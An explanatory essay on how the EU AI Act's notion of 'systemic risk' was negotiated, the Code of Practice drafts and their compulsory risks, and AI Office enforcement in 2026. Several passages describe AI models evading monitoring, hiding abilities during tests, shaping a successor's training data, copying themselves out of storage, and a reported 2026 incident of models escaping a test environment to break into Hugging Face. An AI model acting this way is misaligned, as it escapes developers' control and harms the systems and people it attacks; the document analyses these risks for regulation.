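The recital's list probably came too late to persuade anyone to accept the upper tier in the December deal. It is not in the Spanish presidency's proposal of 28 November, but it is in the Council's note of 26 January 2024. The drafters may have written it only that month, during technical work to align the recitals with the agreed articles. The negotiators already had the international texts in mind in November, however, since that draft asked developers to help with codes of practice "taking into account international approaches".

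### Banks and platforms

Economists used the term "systemic risk" long before AI developers did. They applied it to cases such as a bank failure, where other banks that lent the failed bank money may fail too, harming their own customers and lenders. Hacker and colleagues quote a well-known definition by the economists Kaufman and Scott, the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". After the 2008 crisis, the EU set up a European Systemic Risk Board, whose 2010 founding regulation refers to disruption that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy".

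The definition in the November draft resembled the financial one in referring to a "serious negative impact on products, capital and services". But in finance, systemic risk comes from connections between institutions, while the AI Act attributes it to the capabilities of a single type of model. An economist would recognise a systemic risk if hundreds of hospitals relied on one model and it failed everywhere at once. A pathogen that someone designed with a model's help might kill far more people without any such chain of failures.

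The Digital Services Act of 2022 used the term in another sense. It lists the systemic risks that the largest online platforms and search engines have to assess, but does not define the term. The list includes illegal content, "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights and elections, and harm to public health and to minors. The negotiators used almost the same phrase in the final AI Act, adding "reasonably" before "foreseeable". The definition moved away from the language of finance and towards that of platform law between November 2023 and the final text.

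The two laws also overlap in practice. Under recital 118, a very large search engine that builds a model into its service is presumed to meet the corresponding duties of the AI Act if it follows the Digital Services Act, unless the model poses significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. For such a service, the Digital Services Act may therefore deal with election disinformation, while the AI Act matters mainly for dangers such as weapons and loss of control.

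The term had so many meanings that negotiators could agree on it without agreeing on which risks mattered most. MEPs could associate it with the threats to democracy and rights that they had already regulated on platforms, and governments could associate it with market stability. People worried about catastrophe could point to weapons and loss of control. The drafts do not show whether anyone chose the term for this reason. The Spanish presidency may simply have taken it from the Digital Services Act, on which it had modelled other parts of its October proposal. Carey describes the term's incorporation as late and hasty, which also makes a deliberate strategy less likely. The negotiators left the argument over which risks mattered most to the drafters of the Code of Practice.

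### How researchers filled the gap in 2024

In November 2024, two groups led by Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute published studies meant to help with the Code. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) looked for systemic risks in the academic literature. They searched three databases for terms such as "existential risk", "systemic risk" and "societal harm" alongside AI. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, and the team selected 86 of 1,781 documents.

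From these they derived 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. They also identified 50 sources of risk, such as opaque models and unclear responsibility for harm. They found that systemic risks tend to build up gradually rather than arrive suddenly, which describes declining trust in the news well but not an engineered pandemic.

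The taxonomy is broader than the legal definition. Uuk and colleagues adopted the definition in Article 3(65) but searched the literature on AI in general, and they did not check whether each risk was greater in the most advanced models. They also recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible. Their list is therefore a useful starting point for a developer's risk assessment, but a category's inclusion is not evidence that the danger is real or that the law covers it.

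The other study, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 76 experts on which measures would work. The team first cut a list of 37 measures to 27, partly through a workshop in California. The experts then rated each measure against four risks from recital 110: disruptions of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and bias. Loss of control was not among the four, although some respondents specialised in AI safety.

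| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk (lowest and highest of the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

At least 91% of the experts surveyed thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. But the survey collected opinions, not evidence that the measures work. It also asked respondents to assume that the law required the measures and that competent regulators supervised them. Only 7.9% of the sample, about six people, came from industry, which would have to carry out the measures. Three of the study's six authors worked for the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for strict rules.

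The results still suggest that people who disagree about which risks matter most could support many of the same duties, since majorities favoured all five measures for both weapons and bias. Of these five, Article 55 requires only incident reporting and risk assessment.

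## The dispute over which risks the Code of Practice must cover

The AI Office organised the Code of Practice but gave the writing to 13 independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, who started on 30 September 2024. The European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, a reprint of the Commission's announcement, reports nearly 1,000 other participants.

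The chairs described their methods in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). The AI Office selected them for their expertise and independence, and they could have no financial interest in the outcome. They received 427 submissions before they began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also met MEPs and government representatives, and held separate workshops for the companies that would have to follow the Code.

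One working group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three wrote the part for models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, an Austrian AI researcher, chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake the group on governance. Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction in 2023. Daniel Privitera, one of his vice-chairs, had argued in November 2023 for strict rules on the strongest models. Schaake, a former Dutch liberal MEP, was better known for criticising the power of technology companies over democracy.

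Bengio's appointment gave the catastrophic-risk argument a prominent supporter among the drafters. He shared responsibility for the list of risks, since Samwald's group handled risk assessment and the three groups presented their part of the Code together.

### Four versions of the list

A developer that follows the Code has to analyse every risk on the Code's list and decide whether the danger is acceptable before releasing a model. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025).

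In the table, "compulsory" means developers must treat the risk as systemic. "To be considered" means they must decide whether it is systemic for their model. "Optional" means they may assess it but need not.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
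| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory, as a separate risk | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Possible cause of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Compulsory, including disinformation | Compulsory, including election interference | Compulsory, with no mention of elections or democracy | Compulsory, with a mention of democratic processes |
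| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory if illegal | Optional | To be considered |
| Privacy | Not among the six main risks | To be considered | Optional | To be considered |

The first draft's list of systemic risks mixed very different concerns. Signatories had to base their risk assessments on this list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. Manipulation covered disinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the "oversimplification of knowledge", according to Mondaq's *European AI Office publishes first draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs also suggested that there might be systemic risks beyond those listed, for example to public health (DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*).

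Automated AI research, the use of AI models to develop other models, entered the Code from the debate about advanced AI. The chairs included it in the first draft because it could greatly speed up AI development and have unpredictable results, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU’s draft AI Code*. In December they made it part of "loss of human oversight", and by July it was only one possible cause of loss of control. If a model doubled the speed of a company's research while staff remained fully in charge, the company would have had to assess this as a risk in its own right under the first draft. Under the final text, it has to assess whether the faster research could lead to people losing control, although the ability to automate research is also listed separately as a possible source of systemic risk.

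The definition of loss of control became broader. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024 described powerful autonomous models that might threaten public safety or lead to other systemic risks. The chairs restored the name "loss of control" in March 2025 after participants told them it was clearer. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without requiring that any particular damage follow.

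It is also close to corrigibility, an idea from AI safety research that Parliament had included in Article 28b and the negotiators had dropped. The chairs revived the idea without using the word, and listed "resistance to goal modification" among the possible causes of loss of control.

By contrast, in March the chairs moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration", which providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The list also included risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes, and the risk of false content. In December the chairs had given two examples of discrimination: the use of models in automated decisions about large numbers of people, and the spread of illegal discriminatory patterns from a model to the many systems built on it. The Future of Life Institute had used the second argument in 2022.

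The December draft had not required signatories to assess risks to fundamental rights as a whole either. It put privacy and child sexual abuse material on a secondary list that signatories only promised to consider. The March draft therefore removed a full duty to assess discrimination, but for most other rights it removed only the weaker duty to consider them.

### The negotiators' letter

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act sent a letter of protest to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) includes the full letter. The signatories were Benifei, who signed first; Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the Spanish presidency; and six current or former MEPs from groups ranging from the Greens to the Christian Democrats.

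The eight complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". They wrote that this "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

They began their legal argument with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Act also lists protecting rights and democracy among its general purposes. They then argued that the Code's drafters had confused two questions: which developers have extra duties, and which dangers those developers must look for. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether its developer has the extra duties. Once a model is in the upper tier, they said, its developer must assess every kind of harm in the definition, just as the largest online platforms must assess all the risks listed in the Digital Services Act.

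Finally, the eight pointed to judgments of the EU's Court of Justice that allow only the legislature to decide the essential rules of a law. If the Commission cannot change those rules when it adds details to a law, the drafters of a voluntary code certainly cannot.

The drafting history supports the first part of this argument. The negotiators added fundamental rights to the definition late in the process, and they would have had little reason to do so if they had wanted to let developers ignore those rights.

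But the distinction between developers and dangers does not fit the text as well as the eight signatories suggested. The Act requires the *risk*, and not only the model, to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, a condition the signatories did not address. Discrimination that is no worse in advanced models than in older ones would probably not meet it. The comparison with platforms does not help, because the Digital Services Act has no such condition. Hacker and colleagues, who would like the AI Act to cover more risks, consider this an advantage of the Digital Services Act.

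The eight signatories were right that a code cannot narrow the Act, but the chairs had not claimed that it could. The chairs wrote in the preamble to the third draft that a gap in the Code "does not absolve" developers of their legal duty to assess systemic risks. In practice, though, a company that follows an approved code can expect few questions from the AI Office about risks the code treats as optional, so the signatories had good reason to worry about the wording even if the law stayed the same.

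In a note in the second draft, the AI Office had already pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. It suggested that the list might therefore belong in its own guidelines. This would have made a public authority responsible for choosing the risks, but would not necessarily have produced a longer list.

The eight also made a practical argument in the letter that did not depend on how capable models were. They warned that a company that adopted "more extreme political positions" could use its model to interfere in elections or restrict access to information. A company's owners can deliberately slant a model's answers even if the model is not the most advanced, and the effect depends on how many people use it. The test of advanced capabilities could easily miss this serious danger to democracy.

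Human rights and civil society groups also "roundly criticised" the March draft for downgrading fundamental rights, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. They could point out that researchers had documented discrimination by AI for years, whereas the evidence that models might escape control came mostly from experiments. Critics had made the same argument about present harms in 2023, but it now concerned a text that would guide how companies followed the law.

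Several of the MEPs had, in a sense, changed sides. In April 2023, Benifei and his fellow negotiators asked for new rules on powerful AI but distanced themselves from the "more alarmist statements" in the pause letter. Two years later, Benifei was defending the breadth of those rules against a list made up mostly of the dangers such statements warned about. His opponents had changed more than his priorities, since he had already told Parliament in June 2023 that existing risks mattered more than hypothetical ones.

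The change is clearer for Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn. In 2023 Voss had opposed the high-risk label for ChatGPT, and Hahn had welcomed the lighter rules that replaced it. Both now wanted developers to examine more risks. But none of the eight asked the chairs to remove weapons or loss of control from the compulsory list, so they objected to the list's omissions, not to the catastrophic-risk argument itself.

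### The chairs' case for a short list

The chairs said in March that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They repeated this in a July 2025 statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, and called this condition the "core component" of the Act's definition. They asked the Commission to declare that the extra duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

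This is the best legal argument for the short list, and it explains why manipulation stayed on it while discrimination did not. A more persuasive model can manipulate people more effectively, but a more capable model is not necessarily more prejudiced.

But the condition was already in the Act in December, when the same chairs included discrimination among the compulsory risks. They had listed the condition among their considerations for choosing the risks. So the legal text alone cannot explain what they did in March. They may have changed their minds after reading the 336 submissions on the second draft, or after legal advice. In July they mentioned "challenging legal constraints" without saying what these were.

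Their second reason was that other laws were better suited to the remaining risks, some of which they called serious. They pointed to the AI Act's rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection law and its two laws on digital platforms. As Gilbert + Tobin explain the reasoning, a model's developer cannot know everything that other firms will do with the model, so the firms that build an application should be responsible for its effects on people's rights.

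The chairs' argument is partly convincing for a tool that ranks job applicants, because such tools are high-risk under the Act. But the firm selling the tool cannot retrain an unfair model, which was already a weakness when Microsoft made much the same argument in 2022. The EU has also since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so in 2026 the argument relies on protections that do not yet apply.

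The reverse argument, for keeping weapons on the list, is much stronger, because rules on hiring software or data protection will not stop someone from designing a pathogen.

The chairs also had a practical reason to keep the list of risks short. They wrote the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In July they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones. A large company can afford outside tests and detailed reports on four risks. Requiring the same work on a dozen risks from many more companies would probably have led to weaker tests or complaints that the Code was unworkable.

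Some of the chairs' considerations favoured including catastrophic risks. In the second draft, they gave weight to harms that happen quickly, set off further harms or cannot be reversed, and to harms that a small group can cause. Discrimination fits this description less well than a pandemic, because it can go on for years without a dramatic event. The chairs also asked whether major international documents recognised a risk. Their examples included the G7's code of conduct and an interim scientific report on AI safety that Bengio himself had led.

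The chairs came close to stating the catastrophic-risk argument in full. One principle in the third draft was that commitments should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm". The chairs also wanted a procedure for changing the Code quickly to prevent "an imminent threat of large-scale irreversible harm". They invoked the precautionary principle in the second draft and the final text, particularly for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The Act's definition of systemic risk is less explicit.

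Precaution is a reason to act when evidence is missing. It therefore counters only the argument that loss of control should be removed because nobody could prove the danger. It does not justify leaving out discrimination, for which there was already plenty of evidence.

Supporters of AI safety also had reason to welcome a compulsory list because, before the Code, each company decided which risks its safety policy covered. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the requirement to consider specific types of risk as an improvement on that practice. A short, fixed list is easier to enforce than a long one from which each company chooses.

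### Pressure from companies and the US government

Companies, by contrast, complained that some of the risks were speculative and that the drafters were adding duties the Act did not contain. Their best argument was that some risks are hard to measure. Experts can test whether a model gives correct answers about dangerous pathogens, but they have no agreed test for whether people will lose control of it. A duty to assess such a risk might produce long reports from which regulators learn little.

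The chairs partly anticipated this objection. One of their considerations in December was that methods for assessing a risk must exist or be reasonable to develop. They could also answer that companies would have little reason to develop better tests for loss of control if they never had to run any.

The second complaint had more success. In December the chairs had wanted every signatory to publish its safety framework and its reports on individual models, with some passages removed. In March they required publication only where necessary to assess or reduce a risk, a change made "to better align with the AI Act". They also dropped a duty to record the number of users, because the Act did not require it, and removed the numerical targets for measuring compliance.

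The complaint about speculation does not explain the changes to the list. The chairs removed discrimination, which researchers already knew how to measure, and kept loss of control, which should have been the first risk to go if that complaint had persuaded them.

But companies had another reason to prefer the short list. By 2025 several large developers were already testing their models for weapons and cyberattack risks under their own safety policies. Discrimination is more open-ended, because a model may treat people fairly in one application and unfairly in another. Hacker and colleagues note that a broader list would have made providers' costs harder to calculate. Even a company that considered loss of control far-fetched might therefore have been more willing to assess that risk than to assess risks to every fundamental right.

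Meyer reports that leading American AI companies had increased their lobbying against parts of the Act, but does not name a company that asked for this change. Companies had an opportunity to ask for it at the chairs' workshops with providers. It is plausible that they did and that this influenced the decision, but the published evidence does not establish either.

Benifei told Meyer that he thought there was pressure from the US government, but that it would be naive to expect concessions to satisfy President Trump, "because it would never be enough". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about a month before the March draft appeared, Vice President JD Vance had warned Europe that "tightening the screws" on American technology companies would be a terrible mistake. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said that the EU could not bargain over human rights and democracy to please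 Washington.

The timing and the choice of risks both fit Benifei's suspicion. Rules about disinformation and discrimination were especially likely to annoy the Trump administration, which saw European rules on online content as censorship. But the chairs had already removed the word "disinformation" from the description of manipulation in December 2024, before Trump took office. The duties attached to the risks that remained compulsory also fell mainly on American companies, which made most of the models in the upper tier. A Commission that wanted to please Washington could have pressed the chairs to reduce those companies' duties instead of the number of risks.

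Shortly before the final Code appeared, 46 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, also sought relief, asking for a two-year delay. In the passage that Gilbert + Tobin quote, they complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" rules but did not single out any risk. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause.

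Outside pressure may well have made the chairs or the AI Office more willing to shorten the list, but the Act's condition about advanced capabilities and the chairs' own concern with severe, irreversible harm better explain which risks stayed on it.

### The compromise of July 2025

Schaake responded to the letter by promising to work with everyone involved on the final version. Benifei, who had met the AI Office's experts on the day he and the others sent the letter, expected improvements. He got some of them, even though American pressure continued.

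The four compulsory risks from March remained: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But Samwald and colleagues replaced the optional list with a compulsory procedure. Developers must list other potentially systemic risks from their model, covering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on a long set of examples, including discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, the environment and the concentration of power. They must then analyse these risks and decide which are systemic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must always assess the four risks and are expected to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights.

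The chairs also strengthened the references to rights elsewhere. They added abilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the list of sources of systemic risk, and wrote that manipulation could undermine democratic processes. These changes address the main complaint in the negotiators' letter, so the letter probably contributed to them, though the chairs had also received many other comments.

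The developer still makes the decision, and every additional risk must now meet three conditions, including the one that kept discrimination off the required list in March. One example that developers must consider is sexual images of real people made without their consent. Older image models can also make them, so the developer of a new model could conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. Hacker and colleagues cite Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which produced such images on a large scale on his platform X. The model and the platform caused the harm together, so an assessment based only on how advanced the model is could miss it.

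Gilbert + Tobin write that the drafters "seesawed" on systemic risk and finally tried to compromise. Hacker and colleagues also call the result a compromise, but say the four compulsory risks are largely traditional AI safety concerns. They see the near-absence of fundamental rights from the list as a significant gap, because large-scale discrimination or false information could also threaten democratic institutions. They doubt that the indirect route will make companies and the AI Office take such risks seriously.

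Their description of the outcome is accurate. A developer must fully assess loss of control even if it thinks the danger is remote, but it can drop discrimination after a preliminary analysis. The four risks are a reasonable choice if the upper tier is meant to deal with dangers that only the most advanced models create, although manipulation is the least certain of them. The eight negotiators believed the tier should make the most powerful companies answer for all the serious effects of their models, and for that purpose the list is too short.

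The AI Office can still influence which risks developers cover without rewriting the Code. Developers must consider relevant information from the Office and from the Act's scientific panel when they list additional risks. If either warned that a new model discriminated on a large scale in ways that earlier models did not, the developer would find it much harder to leave discrimination off its list.

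## The final safety chapter and its first use in enforcement

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not explain how. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a procedure for doing so. A company that signs the chapter promises to assess each such model before release and to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Following the chapter does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

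### Following one risk through the procedure

Loss of control is a good example because experts disagree strongly about whether it could happen. A company might have a new model that can write software and do research for days without supervision.

The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it manages systemic risks. For loss of control, it has to define risk tiers, measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It might set the next tier at the point where the model can evade the company's monitoring software in more than 1% of attempts when testers tell it to try. It then has to describe the safeguards it would need at that tier and estimate when one of its models will reach it. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

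Next, the company identifies the risks its model poses. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company therefore cannot drop loss of control as too speculative. The chapter defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that keeps working around its developers' corrections could meet this definition even if it is no more intelligent than they are.

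The company then writes scenarios of how this might happen. In one, the model switches off a monitoring program because it slows the model's work. In another, the model alters its successor's training data so that the new model will have the same aims.

The company analyses these scenarios with tests that are at least state of the art. Testing for loss of control is unusually difficult because a model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers must use methods that make this less likely, and they need suitable access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. For most risks, the drafters considered 20 working days enough for a set of tests.

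Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already passed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the company must count the missing tests as an additional source of uncertainty. This requirement brings back much of the outside testing that the Spanish presidency had proposed in October 2023 and the negotiators had left out of Article 55. However, the company chooses the testers, whereas the presidency wanted the AI Office to approve them.

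The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can give the estimate in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high". Suppose the testers find that the model evades monitoring in 0.3% of attempts. Nobody knows how to convert that figure into a probability that people will lose control of the model, so the company would probably use words. Allowing estimates in words partly answers the objection that loss of control is impossible to measure, but it also makes the estimates hard for anyone else to check.

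The company now has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that accounts for the possibility that the model will improve after the tests, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that safeguards will fail. Doubling the measured rate of 0.3% gives 0.6%, which is below the company's 1% tier, but multiplying it by five gives 1.5%, and the model then needs the safeguards of the next tier. The chapter requires an "appropriate" margin but does not define how large that is.

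If the risk is not acceptable, the company has to reduce it and repeat the assessment before proceeding. It could add a second monitoring system, take away some of the model's tools, or offer the model only to customers it has vetted. It also has to protect the model against theft, including theft by the model itself. The drafters count AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees. One safeguard they list is sandboxes (closed environments in which a model can run code without reaching other computers).

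Finally, the company explains its decision in a Model Report. It must justify why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold, and include at least five random examples from each relevant test. It must also describe how it uses the model to develop or monitor other models. This matters for loss of control because a flawed model could pass its flaws on.

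The company gives the AI Office the report by the day it releases the model, or up to 15 working days later if the Office has an interim report and believes the company is acting in good faith. The chapter does not require the Office to approve the model, so customers could be using it before anyone at the Office has read the full report. The company generally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

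### Who is responsible, and what happens when something goes wrong

The company must divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. In the arrangement the drafters recommend, a board committee oversees risk management, and executives such as the head of research manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not also run research or product development. An internal auditor checks whether the system works. The separation matters because a head of research who wants to release a model on time has a reason to find its risks acceptable.

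The company also has to watch the model after release and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline for the initial report runs from the day it learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or a model copying itself out of secure storage;
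- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

These categories depend only on the harm an incident caused. If the imaginary model ignored a shutdown command for an hour but did no damage, the event would fit the definition of loss of control but none of the four categories. It would count as a near miss, which may be the only kind of warning anyone gets of a risk whose worst form might be irreversible. The company might have to review its framework and revise its Model Report, but it would not have to file an incident report within days.

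### Precaution without a limit on risk

Several parts of the procedure reflect the catastrophic-risk argument. Before releasing a model, a company has to prepare for abilities that its models do not yet have. It must also leave a larger safety margin when there is more uncertainty. The drafters also concluded from the precautionary principle that companies should extrapolate current trends in AI research when identifying risks.

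The safety chapter does not set a maximum acceptable risk. One company might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe and another only one in a million. Both could follow the procedure if they justified their choices, unless the AI Office objected.

The chapter also has exemptions that are hard to reconcile with precaution. A company can skip outside testing if its model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than a "safe reference model" and the company knows of no other reason to think the new model is more dangerous. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the procedure, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider it unsafe. This avoids pointless work on minor updates, but a danger that nobody noticed in the old model could also be missed in the new one if the company skips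 outside testing.

Protection against theft has a similar weakness. A company must at least plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A foreign intelligence service could spend much more, but the company has to defend against one only if it expects such an attack.

There are good reasons to leave so much to the companies. They know their models best, and a limit written in 2025 might have measured the wrong thing by 2026. France, Germany and Italy made a similar point about untested rules in 2023. But companies also profit from releasing models, so the AI Office, which does not, has the task of checking their judgement.

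### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares lists under the name of its platform, X, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Musk's company said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far. It accepted the part of the Code closest to the catastrophic-risk argument and rejected the part that mainly protects artists and publishers. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, so the choice may reflect his convictions. It may also reflect the work involved, since a developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities can follow the safety chapter with less effort than it would take to change how it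 collects training data.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that month that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He was right about some details. For example, the safety chapter normally requires outside testers, which Article 55 does not mention. But if Meta has a model in the upper tier, it still has to comply with Article 55 in some other way.

Mistral's signature is more surprising, since in 2023 the company had opposed regulating any model and in July 2025 it was still asking for a two-year delay. The text it signed requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of loss of control. Signing is weak evidence that Mistral had come to fear such a loss, because it gives a company a predictable way to show that it complies, whatever it thinks of the reasons for the rules.

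### New powers and a small staff

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel companies, where before it could only work with them informally. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers: the Office can request documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to correct a problem or take the model off the market. A company that ignores a request, or answers it incompletely or misleadingly, risks a fine for that alone.

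The amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but did not affect the powers that began on 2 August, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that some high-risk rules now start in December 2027 and others, for AI built into regulated products, in August 2028. A developer of a frontier model therefore has to assess loss of control now, while a firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants has more than a year before it must meet the high-risk rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal had included rules for such hiring tools but none for frontier models.

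The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the Code's four compulsory risks and adds "threats to fundamental rights". It also mentions recent public concern about AI acting outside human control. Brando Benifei and other negotiators had protested in 2025 that the Code neglected rights. Adding fundamental rights to the list does not change the Code, but it suggests that the AI Office might ask companies about more than the four risks.

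It is unclear whether the Office has enough staff to make these requests. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. A Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 of the Office's 145 employees. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's drafters had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They also advised the Commission to pay more and recruit faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done to attract researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

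The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientists and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. It has opened a confidential channel for employees to report violations, as the drafters had recommended.

Such a channel may be especially valuable for loss-of-control risks. A regulator with 36 or 38 specialists cannot repeat every company's tests, and an employee might notice that a model evaded its monitors during training when outsiders probably would not.

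The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He thinks the requests show that the Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready and either to have signed the Code or to comply in another way.

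On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of the chapter's rules on responsibility. It focuses on the four roles because the Commission thought they most needed clarification. The study interprets them with the usual methods of EU law, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers companies a detailed checklist. A checklist makes it easier to see whether a company has a chief risk officer, but not whether that officer has any influence.

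### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models left a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Experts told Soares that the incident illustrated both loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks.

The incident partly fits the Code's definition of loss of control. OpenAI had evidently failed to direct its models reliably, but it may still have been able to shut them down. The incident is therefore good evidence that models can act against their developers' intentions outside a laboratory, but much weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control of one. Before 2026, critics could say that the evidence for this risk came mostly from experiments, but that argument is now harder to make.

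The safety chapter, which OpenAI had signed, requires an initial report on a serious cyberattack within five days. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required OpenAI to report this incident but might not require companies to report future ones. OpenAI notified the AI Office and described the events on its website. The chapter would also have required OpenAI to check whether its safety framework was still adequate if the incident gave it reasonable grounds for doubt.

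In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post" and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. If OpenAI notified the Office before it published the post, he was wrong about how the EU found out. His larger complaint would still hold, because a regulator that hears about dangerous behaviour only when companies choose to disclose it cannot know what they leave out.

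The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, also criticised Europe's "silence" after the incident. The criticism was somewhat unfair in July, because the Office could not yet issue orders or fines.

Benifei's concern looked more justified in September, when independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not filed an incident report with the AI Office. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion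 forum.

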